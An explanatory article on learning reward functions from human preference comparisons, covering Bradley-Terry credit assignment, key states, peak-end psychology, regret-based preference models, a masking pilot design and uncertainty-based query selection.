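# Learning rewards from human preferences when a few key states decide the label

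## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where single states come in

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, when nobody can write down a formula for what it should achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Training searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. An engineer normally has to supply the reward function, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot that should clean a table. Preference-based methods instead learn the reward function from a person, the *annotator*, who watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. A program then fits a reward function to many of these answers. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues point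 out that this suits tasks people find hard to demonstrate, such as steering a many-jointed, non-human body (*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, 2019).

However, each answer covers a whole clip, while the reward function has to assign a number to every step in it. The annotator may have based the answer on just one of those steps.

### The training loop

Most later work follows the pattern that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set for deep neural networks. Three processes run side by side:

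- The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the predicted reward.
- The program cuts *segments*, short sequences of states and actions, out of the recorded behaviour and puts them to the annotator in pairs. Each pair is a *query*. The annotator watches two clips of one to two seconds and answers that one is better, that they are equal, or that no comparison is possible (the program discards these last cases). The answer is the *preference label*.
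- A neural network, the *reward model*, trains on all labels so far, and its updated predictions go back to the policy.

The processes have to run together because the policy keeps reaching situations that no earlier label covered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

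In this loop, labels are harder to get than simulated practice. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time per experiment. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics studies avoid this human work by using a *scripted labeller*, a program that computes the answer from a known reward. *SPEAR* (2026) objects that this is unrealistic, because learning from comparisons is meant for cases where no such reward exists.

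Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. In segment A, the arm reaches for the cup, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the left half of the table and sets it down on the shelf. In segment B, the arm reaches, grasps and lifts in the same way, but carries the cup over the right half of the table and drops it. The annotator picks A because of the drop, but the label records only that A was preferred.

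### From returns to probabilities

The reward model predicts a reward r_t for each step t. The sum over a segment is the segment's *return*, R(A) or R(B). To connect returns with labels, Christiano and colleagues use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here P is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A. It depends only on the difference between the two segments' returns, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings determines their predicted chances of winning. P is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.73 when A's return is higher by 1, and 0.993 when it is higher by 5. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change P, so the labels cannot fix the zero point of the reward scale.

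Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is

L = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

with y = 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if B, and 0.5 for a tie. In words, the penalty is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the answer that the annotator in fact gave. If the annotator chose A, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3.

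A plain, undiscounted sum assumes that the annotator does not care when things happen within a clip, as Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that it also assumes the annotator gives every step equal weight, and they suspect that this helps explain why the method needs so many labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) objects to scoring segments by summed reward at all. It cites evidence that labels computed this way do not match human judgements, and argues that scripted labels should follow regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Regret took too much computation in those tasks, so the study compared whole runs instead of segments, which made it harder to tell which steps mattered.

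### Why every step gets the same credit

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps of a segment caused its label. The standard model does not address this problem, as a short derivation shows.

Suppose the annotator chose A, so that L = −log P. Differentiating with respect to the return of A gives

∂L/∂R(A) = −(1 − P)

The return is a sum, so raising any one r_t raises R(A) by the same amount. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the predicted reward of each step in A is also −(1 − P), and for each step in B it is +(1 − P). Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the predicted reward of each step in A up in proportion to 1 − P and that of each step in B down by the same amount. Before the reward model has learned anything, P = 0.5, so all five steps of A get a push of +0.5 and all five steps of B get a push of −0.5, whether or not they affected the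 label.

Any loss that depends on a segment only through its unweighted sum of predicted rewards pushes the reward at every step in that segment equally, whether or not the loss uses the logistic curve. For example, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which changes the size of the push but leaves it equal across steps.

Some of the false credit disappears at once. Reaching, grasping and lifting occur in both segments, so their pushes cancel. Carrying the cup over the right half of the table occurs only in B, and it takes exactly as much blame as the drop. To clear it, the reward model needs another label that breaks the pattern, for example one in which the annotator prefers an arm that carries the cup over the right half and sets it down to an arm that carries it over the left half and drops it:

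| Step | Push from A against B | Push from the added label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, grasp, lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry over left half | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Carry over right half | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Set down on shelf | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Drop | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The table assumes a reward model that stores a separate number for each step and changes it by the full push each time. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so credit given to one state also changes the rewards of similar states, and the cancellation is only approximate.

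So the labels can eventually be enough to assign credit correctly if they include the right contrasts, but a small set of labels often doesn't. Many reward functions then give the preferred segments the higher return, and training settles on one of them arbitrarily, as Verma and Metcalf (2024) describe in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. That function may get the returns right but the rewards within each segment wrong, in which case it fails on behaviour that the labels did not cover.

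*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses small grid worlds to provoke this failure. In one of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and end there, still water coincides with success, so a reward model can learn to reward still water. A variant adds obstacles that halt the agent in random places, which makes it more likely that some comparison will expose the mistake. Over five training runs per task, the difference between good and bad results depended mostly on how often the reward model had learned to reward the feature that accompanied success.

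More labels of the same kind do not solve this problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 scripted preferences for each of several simulated robot-arm tasks. In a task where the arm feeds a patient, the reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, yet the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60.3% of attempts, against 99.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. In a target-reaching task, the reward model's accuracy was 96.6%, and the success rates were 10.0% with the learned reward and 82.7% with the true one. Nearly all the feeding runs approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth shrank together with the real distance. The reward model based its reward on the signed difference, and the robot moved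 the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Here the false credit goes to a feature of the states rather than to a particular step, but it persists for the same reason: too few comparisons distinguished the two explanations.

Equal pushes can also make the learned reward nearly the same at every step. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that a standard model predicted along segments of a simulated box-closing task and found them almost flat, unlike the true reward. They explain that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one scores higher. More precisely, the push shrinks with 1 − P and never reaches zero, but it shrinks fast in long segments. Over 50 steps, a gap of 0.1 per step adds up to a lead of 5, so P is 0.993 and each step receives a push of only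 0.007. A small uniform rise in reward is then enough to fit the label, and the remaining push is too weak to do much to single out the step that decided it.

The standard model can still work well. With 700 labels per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the performance of training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, and human labels were typically only slightly less effective than scripted ones. Equal credit probably hurts some tasks far more than others. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained on rewards that the standard model learned from 100 labels closed the box in 1.6% of attempts but pulled a lever in 98.0%.

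Showing annotators single states instead of clips could be a way to avoid the credit problem. Christiano and colleagues tried this with single frames in their continuous control tasks and found that they would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. People also took a while to understand very short clips. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, which reflects the same credit problem.

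### What importance weights change

An *importance weight* w_t measures how much step t counts towards the label. Kim and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …. Raising r_t by some amount then raises the return by w_t times that amount, so the push is w_t(1 − P) on each step of the preferred segment and −w_t(1 − P) on each step of the rejected one. If every weight is 1, this is the standard model.

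Gao and colleagues make the weights within a segment add up to 1, which keeps returns on a similar scale across segments. Suppose that in segment B the drop has a weight of 0.8 and the other four steps have 0.05 each. At P = 0.5, the predicted reward for the drop then goes down by 0.4 and the reward for each other step by 0.025. The reward for carrying the cup over the right half is still lowered when it shouldn't be, but only by a sixteenth as much as the reward for the drop, and a single label is enough to produce this difference.

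The weights add a complication because a step's weight can depend on the segment around it. If nothing stands out in segment A and each of its steps has a weight of 0.2, reaching for the cup gains 0.1 from A and loses only 0.025 from B, whereas in the standard model the gain and loss cancelled exactly.

The label, not the weight, determines whether a step's reward goes up or down. This matters when a segment mixes good and bad actions. Suppose one arm grasps the cup, carries it most of the way and then drops it, while another never finds the cup. An annotator may well prefer the arm that got further. The standard model then raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment by 0.5, including the drop. Putting a weight of 0.8 on the drop, because it is the most striking moment, would still raise its reward by 0.4, while the grasp would gain next to nothing. The weight belongs on the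 grasp, which decided this label. *PAWS* (2026), a method that gives all steps of a segment the same weight when it updates the policy, lists such mixed segments among its limitations and suggests learning a weight per step.

In Kim and colleagues' approach, the weights are used only while training the reward model. The policy then learns from r_t alone.

### Key states

Weighting helps most when a few steps carry most of the weight. The central assumption in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) is that only a few states in a long sequence are critical to the preference. A *key state* is one whose presence or absence in a segment largely decides the label. Kim and colleagues and Gao and colleagues assume something similar, and both cite psychological evidence that people judge an experience by a few moments.

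Key states are defined in terms of the label, so the same state can be key in one query and not in another. If the arm drops the cup in both segments, the annotator has to choose between them on other grounds. An annotator who judges only how smoothly the arm moves may ignore the drop.

A state's importance to the label is also different from its reward. The drop is a key state with a low reward. Holding the cup upright deserves a high reward at every step, but it doesn't decide the label if the arm does it throughout both segments. For this reason, Verma and Metcalf estimate importance with a separate network and do not treat a state's importance as its reward.

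Zhang and Kashima's results for the Atari game BeamRider, in which the player's ship fights off enemy craft, show that an important state can often be a bad one. They trained on scripted labels, took the most heavily weighted state from each of 60 segments, and sorted these states by eye. The largest group, 25%, showed the player's ship being destroyed. In another 16.7%, the player had fired missiles with enemies present, and in 11.6%, an enemy was destroyed with no enemy missiles present.

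## Finding out whether labels depend on a few states

Zhang and Kashima found their important states in labels generated by a script. A person answering the same queries may overlook things that a program would count, so it is worth checking whether the annotators' labels depend on a few states in the task at hand, and if so, why, before building a reward model around key states.

### Three causes with different consequences

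A few events may determine how well a task went. If the only thing that matters when moving the cup is whether it reaches the shelf in one piece, a label that depends only on the drop leaves nothing out. The reward model should then learn a large penalty for the drop and values near zero for the other steps, and importance weights can help it learn this from fewer labels.

Alternatively, the annotator may notice or remember only some moments. Suppose the arm in segment A brushes against a person's hand on its way to the shelf. The annotator would have objected, but was watching the cup and chose A. Importance weights fitted to such labels will correctly show that the cup decided them, but the reward model will still learn nothing about the hand. More labels collected the same way will leave out the same information, so the remedy is to change what annotators see, how fast they see it, or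 what the question asks.

A label may also depend on only a few states because the two segments are alike almost everywhere else. In the cup example, both arms reach, grasp and lift in the same way, so these steps cannot affect the label, however much the annotator values a careful grasp. This is a result of the query, and a query comparing a careful grasp with a clumsy one would reveal that preference. In the standard model, the upward and downward pushes on the reward cancel for shared steps, but importance weights can leave these steps with some false credit.

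A label that depends on a few states fully describes what the person wants only if the value of the task lies in a few events. We can't tell what caused a high importance weight on a step from the weight alone, and several causes can operate in the same query.

### Peaks and endings

Much of the case for weighting rests on psychology. The *peak-end rule* is the finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. *Duration neglect* is the related finding that its length hardly affects their judgement. Kim and colleagues cite a 2000 work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments.

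The experiment closest to an annotator's job is one by Varey and Kahneman, in which participants judged somebody else's experience. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) summarise it in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*. Participants read series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that a person had supposedly given every five minutes, for example while standing in an uncomfortable position. The peak rating plus the final rating accounted for 94% of the variance in the overall judgements, and duration for only 3% more. Participants reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort to the shorter series. The peak plus the final rating predicts this order (12 against 16), while the sum of the ratings predicts the opposite (19 against 15).

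In their first study, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students six pleasant films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as one of an amputation. Each film had a long version of one to two minutes and a short version made from roughly its first third, and each student saw one version of each film. The students moved a knob to show how they felt from second to second, then rated each film as a whole. The correlation between the overall rating and the sum of peak and final feeling, computed for each student and then averaged, was 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. The correlations between the overall rating and duration were 0.13 and 0.25, and they fell to 0.06 and −0.02 after controlling for peak and final feeling.

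Fredrickson and Kahneman's results are good evidence for duration neglect but weaker evidence that single moments decide a judgement. They wanted to vary only length, so they picked plotless films in which little changed from beginning to end. For the unpleasant films, peak and final feeling correlated at 0.91. They also calculated the average feeling over each film and report that it added no information.

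A later meta-analysis also leaves unclear whether overall judgements depend on a few moments or on the average of all of them. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgements (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The plain average of all moments predicted the judgements about as well. The beginning and the least intense moment had weaker effects, and duration had practically none.

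Most preference-based methods compare two segments of equal length, so ranking them by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. The meta-analysis therefore supports the standard model about as much as it supports a model that counts only peaks and ends. Duration neglect also matters little when the lengths are equal. This evidence falls well short of justifying asking annotators to rate only peaks and ends.

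The effects may also be weaker in annotators. In an earlier study, Fredrickson asked people to judge a new acquaintance after several conversations. Their overall impression closely matched how they had felt in the final conversation, but only if they believed the relationship was over. A segment usually comes from partway through a run, so its last frame may not count as an ending in this sense.

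Memory probably plays a smaller part too. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second study, 96 students ranked the same films. For unpleasant films, the correlation between duration and rank was 0.24 among students who knew about the ranking task beforehand and 0.12 among those who had to rank from memory. Annotators resemble the first group because they know the question before the clips start and answer within seconds.

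### Evidence from players' eyes

Kim and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), for the claim that video game players take longer and move their eyes more often before deciding in states that can lead to a large reward or penalty. The study offers this as a hypothesis rather than a result.

Zhang, Walshe and colleagues recorded four amateur players for 117 hours across 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at 20 frames per second while the player held one down. This let them record the decision time and eye movements for each of nearly 8 million actions. To illustrate the hypothesis, they show two frames from Frostbite. In a simple situation the player looked at one spot and decided in 217 milliseconds, while in a complicated one the player looked at several spots and took 1,158 milliseconds.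 Two frames cannot establish a general pattern, but the dataset contains the decision time and immediate reward for every frame, so a proper test should be possible.

Even a positive result would be hard to interpret. The hypothesis also covers states that require sophisticated planning, so a long decision may mean that a state is difficult rather than important. The dataset has clearer results about places on the screen than about moments in time. Imitation agents that also received a prediction of where a human would look scored higher in 19 of the 20 games.

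Another of their examples is more useful for judging annotators. In the game Freeway, running at its normal 60 frames per second, a player was looking at one car, and 205 milliseconds later a different car hit the player's chicken, before the player had time to look across. An annotator who watches a one-second clip at full speed could easily miss an event in the same way.

These studies cover felt experience, written ratings and playing a game, but none involved comparing clips of an agent. They make it plausible that annotators rely on a few moments, but they cannot show how often that happens.

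### Why only mistakes may count

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare segments of an agent's behaviour. They propose that people judge how well the agent acted rather than how much reward it collected.

Let V\*(s) be the return that the best possible policy would expect from state s onwards. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in that state and following the best policy afterwards. The *optimal advantage* of the action is the difference:

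A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of −A\* over its steps, and the regret model uses it in place of the return:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Only suboptimal actions add to a segment's regret. For example, segments A and B might have 50 steps each, with every action optimal except one in B that has an advantage of −2. Because of that one step out of 100, the regrets are 0 for A and 2 for B, and the probability that A is preferred is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

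Under the regret model, labels do not always depend on a few states. If each of the 50 actions in B had an advantage of −0.04, the regret would still be 2 and P would still be 0.88, but every step would contribute equally. Labels should depend on a few states when the agent acts well apart from rare, serious errors, and on many states when it still acts poorly everywhere. If the regret model is right, labels should therefore depend on fewer states as the policy improves, and a pilot run on early behaviour could miss this effect.

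*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates how the regret model differs from the standard model. An agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both returns are −2, so the standard model gives each segment a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. Each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the agent uses one step to move away and needs another to return. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model gives the first segment a probability of 0.98.

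An end state can decide a label even when the agent received no reward during the segment. If actions have predictable results, the values of all the states in between cancel out of the sum, which leaves

regret = V\*(first state) − (return + V\*(last state))

Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. In one segment, a car drives from a safe position towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash costs 10, a scrape costs 1, and the first crash is no longer avoidable when the clip ends:

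| Segment | V\* at start | Return | V\* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard model gives the escape a probability of 0.27 because its return is lower. The regret model gives it a probability above 0.99, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose it.

Asking the annotator and computing advantages might identify different key states for the same label. The annotator sees the problem in the last frame, but the action with the negative advantage is the earlier one after which the car could no longer stop.

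The example also shows why a strong effect of endings is ambiguous. It could come from how people look back on an experience, as in the peak-end rule, or from what will happen next, as in the regret model. The ending is part of the task's value only in the regret model.

Chance can also affect which states seem important. If a robot grasps a cup correctly and the handle happens to break, the robot has made no mistake under the regret model. But the falling cup may be the most striking moment in the clip, and an annotator who judges outcomes would treat it as a key state.

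### What the human study found

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned to steer a delivery van across a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, while road surfaces, roadblocks and coins added or subtracted small amounts. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues excluded participants who had not understood the task, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

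They scored each model's predictions of these labels with the cross-entropy loss used to train reward models. Always guessing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The standard model reached 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These three losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the answer a person actually gave. The regret model predicts better than the standard model, but it leaves much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

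A more specific test used only pairs of segments with the same difference in return, so return could not explain the choices. Among these pairs, people's preferences still had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the change in the value of the agent's state from the start to the end of the segment. This is direct evidence that people consider the state the agent ends up in.

The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the standard model when training sets had only about 18 to 90 labels. With larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal policies.

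The study provides limited evidence about key states. It tested whether regret predicts labels, not whether one or two steps decide them. Participants learned the true rewards beforehand, which annotators normally don't. Knox and colleagues also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This is a reasonable attention check, but it guarantees that the most dramatic event in the task decides labels in the expected direction. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

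### The question changes the answer

People's labels also depend on how the researcher collects them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and tried to get people to judge by return or by regret. They showed some participants the return or regret of each segment, trained others to work it out, and changed only the question for others. The table shows whether participants' labels were significantly closer to the intended model than a control group's.

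| Change | People per group | Towards return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train on the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgement by return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret. In a variant of the game with random teleports, ten people per group answered either the regret question or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which draws attention to where the van ends up. Neither question moved labels significantly towards its own target, but the "start with" question unintentionally moved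 them significantly towards regret.

All the participants had learned the rewards of the game they were judging, so the interventions mostly changed how they used those rewards. Changing the wording alone had a small effect, and groups of nine or ten people are too small to estimate its size precisely. Still, it means that the states that decide the label depend on the question as well as the task. Asking about immediate outcomes directs annotators to events inside the clip, while asking about decisions directs them to the actions that led to those events. A 2025 study in the *European Journal of Personality*, co-authored by Mitja Back, reports a comparable result for well-being, where the effects of peaks and endings depended on whether people were asked for a global or a more specific judgement.

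People may also lean towards regret without being trained to. After the switch to a new game, the control group's labels fitted the regret model better than the labels of people trained to judge by return fitted the standard model. Closer agreement with a model also doesn't guarantee a better reward function. Training people on the same game to judge by return made their labels fit the standard model better, but the rewards learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because the standard model cannot determine the zero point of the reward, which matters in a game that ends at a goal.

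### A pilot with masked moments

A team can test for key states in its own task before choosing a reward model. The test needs human annotators, since a scripted labeller only reflects the rule that its programmer gave it. A version with about 100 queries could look like this:

1. Choose the queries the way the project will choose them later, and fix the wording of the question and the playback speed. Collect one label per query, and ask annotators to choose one of the two clips.
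2. Without looking at the labels, list the candidate moments in each query, such as a drop, a collision or the last half second.
3. Make two altered copies of each query. In one, cover the candidate moments with grey frames. In the other, cover the same number of frames at random places outside the candidate moments. Always cover the same time window in both clips, so that the grey frames don't reveal which clip contained the event.
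4. Have new annotators label the original query and the two altered copies. Nobody should see more than one version of the same query.
5. For each version, count how many of the new labels differ from those collected in step 1.

Relabelling the original clips measures agreement between annotators. If 15 of the 100 labels change, agreement is 85%. If annotators choose the left and right clips equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, so agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. If 40 labels changed, the pilot could hardly detect any effect of the masks, because they could change few additional labels.

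Now suppose that 18 labels change with random masks and 45 with masks over the candidate moments. The difference of 27 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 45% is also more than it seems. An annotator who has lost the only basis for a choice has to guess, and half of the guesses will match the earlier label. If a share k of the labels depends entirely on the candidate moments, and the rest behave as they do under random masks, then

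k = (0.45 − 0.18) / (0.50 − 0.18) = 0.84

With only 100 queries, the true share could be anywhere from about half to all of the labels. A rate well above 50% would instead mean that the remaining steps favour the other clip. This can happen when one arm does everything better than the other and then drops the cup.

Masking can fail when later frames reveal the event. If grey frames hide the drop but the cup is lying on the floor afterwards, the annotator can work out what happened. In such cases it is better to end both clips before the event, and to compare this with cutting an equally long stretch from the beginning instead.

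A large effect of the masks shows that labels depend on the candidate moments, but not why. To check for overlap between segments, the team can count the steps at which the two segments differ noticeably, and separately examine queries whose segments differ at nearly every step. If the masks have little effect on those queries, the choice of queries caused the labels to depend on so few moments. To check for missed events, the team can show the unaltered clips to more annotators at quarter speed, with replay. If labels change much more often than they did at normal speed, that suggests people had overlooked something. If the masks still have a large effect on clips that differ throughout and that people have watched slowly, the task's value probably does lie in those few events. High agreement between annotators does not establish this, because they may all have been watching the cup.

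Earlier studies used methods similar to several parts of this procedure. Fredrickson and Kahneman compared short and long versions of the same films and showed each person only one version of each, but they chose films in which the part missing from the short version contained nothing new. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had different groups label the same pairs under different conditions, which allowed a paired comparison. Knox and colleagues held return constant to isolate the influence of start and end states. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues paused games, which is similar to slowing playback, but they did this for people who were playing rather than judging.

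None of these studies masked candidate moments and compared the result with random masks. A team could first test this method where the answer is known, such as in a delivery game whose players have learned that hitting a sheep costs 50 dollars. If hiding the collision and its aftermath changes no more labels than a random mask does, the masking method is at fault.

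## Choosing which segments to compare

An annotator can judge only the events that appear in the clips. Most of a run is usually ordinary movement between events, so segments cut at random often leave out the events that would have decided the label.

### How often random segments contain a key event

Suppose every run lasts 500 steps and has three key events. The arm grasps the cup at step 125, clears an obstacle at step 250 and sets the cup down at step 375, and each of these can go well or badly. Segments last 50 steps, so a segment can start at any of 451 steps, and 50 of these starting points place a given event inside it. The events are too far apart for one segment to contain two of them. A random segment therefore contains an event with probability

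3 × 50 / 451 = 0.33

In a random pair, neither segment contains an event 45% of the time, exactly one does 44% of the time, and both do 11% of the time. Out of 200 labeled queries, 89 have no event, 89 have an event in one segment, and 22 have an event in both. These figures are the same for any three events that are more than 50 steps apart and more than 50 steps from either end of the run.

The 89 queries without an event provide no direct information about grasping, clearing or setting down. They still have some use if the annotator calls them ties, because a tie pulls the two predicted returns together and can remove credit wrongly given to ordinary movement. Christiano and colleagues found that ties help the reward model as long as they are not too common. But an annotator who has to prefer one segment will choose based on minor differences, and the standard model then spreads the credit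 for that choice over 100 steps.

Comparisons of a successful attempt with a failed one are even rarer. Only about 7 of the 200 queries show the same event in both segments. If half of all attempts succeed, about 4 of those 7 compare a success with a failure.

The calculation counts an event only if it happens inside the segment. The instructions to labelers determine whether its aftermath also counts. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, and to treat the clip as average play if a game character had died before it began. Without such a rule, a cup lying on the floor could decide the label of a segment that starts after the drop, and the reward model would penalize the aftermath.

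The timing of the queries also matters. In their robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues took 175 of the 700 comparisons from an untrained policy. If an untrained arm never grasps the cup, none of those 175 labels can involve a successful grasp. The team then gradually reduced the labelling rate, to half its initial value after 2 million frames, so that some labels remained for behaviour the agent learned later.

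### How long a segment should be

A longer segment is more likely to contain an event, but it also contains more steps that could have caused the label. The table shows the same calculation for three lengths, again with 200 labels.

| Segment length | No event | Event in one segment | Event in both | Steps per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 142 | 53 | 5 | 50 |
| 50 | 89 | 89 | 22 | 100 |
| 100 | 13 | 75 | 112 | 200 |

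The number of queries with an event in exactly one of the two segments peaks at 100, when segments are about 72 steps long. Going from 50 to 72 steps adds 11 such queries, but each query then has 144 candidate steps instead of 100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the reward model assigns credit within a segment. If it gives every step equal credit, the shorter segments are probably better.

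Very short segments are hard for people to understand. For longer clips, Christiano and colleagues found that viewing time grew roughly in proportion to length, and they chose the shortest length at which this held. Their clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games. In Qbert, their agent never got past the first level with human labels, and they suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing.

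How well a person understands a clip depends on its length in seconds, but credit assignment gets harder as the number of steps grows. A 1.5-second clip contained 15 steps in some of the robotics tasks and 60 in others, so for the same viewing time there were four times as many steps that could have decided the label.

Later work commonly uses segments of 50 steps. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) all use this length in their main experiments. These experiments rely on scripted labellers, which need no context and are not slowed by long clips, so the convention is little evidence of what length suits people.

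Zhou and Biyik also ran tests on real recordings of robot arms, knowing only whether each run had succeeded. They always compared a whole successful run with a whole failed one, each 100 steps long. Every query therefore includes the outcome, but any of the 200 steps in the two runs could have caused it.

### Choosing queries by uncertainty

Instead of drawing pairs at random, a program can look for queries whose answers it cannot yet predict. Christiano and colleagues used *ensemble disagreement*:

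1. Train three reward models on different random samples of the labels collected so far.
2. Draw ten times as many candidate pairs as the annotator will see.
3. Let each reward model predict the answer to each candidate query.
4. Send the annotator the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

They call this a crude approximation, and in their own tests with scripted labels it did worse than random choice in some tasks.

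*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which reward model is right. Let P_i be the probability that model i gives to the annotator preferring segment A. The entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. It is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. Then

gain = H(average of the P_i) − average of the H(P_i)

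The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right, for example because the two segments are equally good. The table compares the measures for an ensemble of two models.

| Predictions | Variance | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
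| 0.59 and 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Choosing the query with the highest entropy doesn't distinguish the first query, whose answer would give the models no new information, from the last. Variance separates those two but ranks the middle queries equally. Information gain favours the third because one model makes a firm prediction there, and an unexpected answer would be strong evidence against that model.

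Estimating information gain requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty along only 200 directions in the network's parameter space. They first train the network on 8 labelled queries and save 200 snapshots of its parameters during training. A matrix decomposition of these snapshots gives the directions in which the parameters varied most. They represent the uncertainty as a bell-shaped distribution over positions along these directions, and update it after each new label with an extended Kalman filter, a method also used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. To choose the next query, the program draws 100 reward models from the distribution and uses them to look for the pair with the highest information gain in a pool of 150,000.

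Zhou and Biyik tested this and four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, with 60 further queries each. Throughout training, they measured how well the reward model predicted held-out labels. The table shows how much this score improved when they chose queries by information gain instead of at random.

| Representation of uncertainty | Improvement over random choice | p-value |
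|---|---|---|
| Subspace with Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained parameters) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

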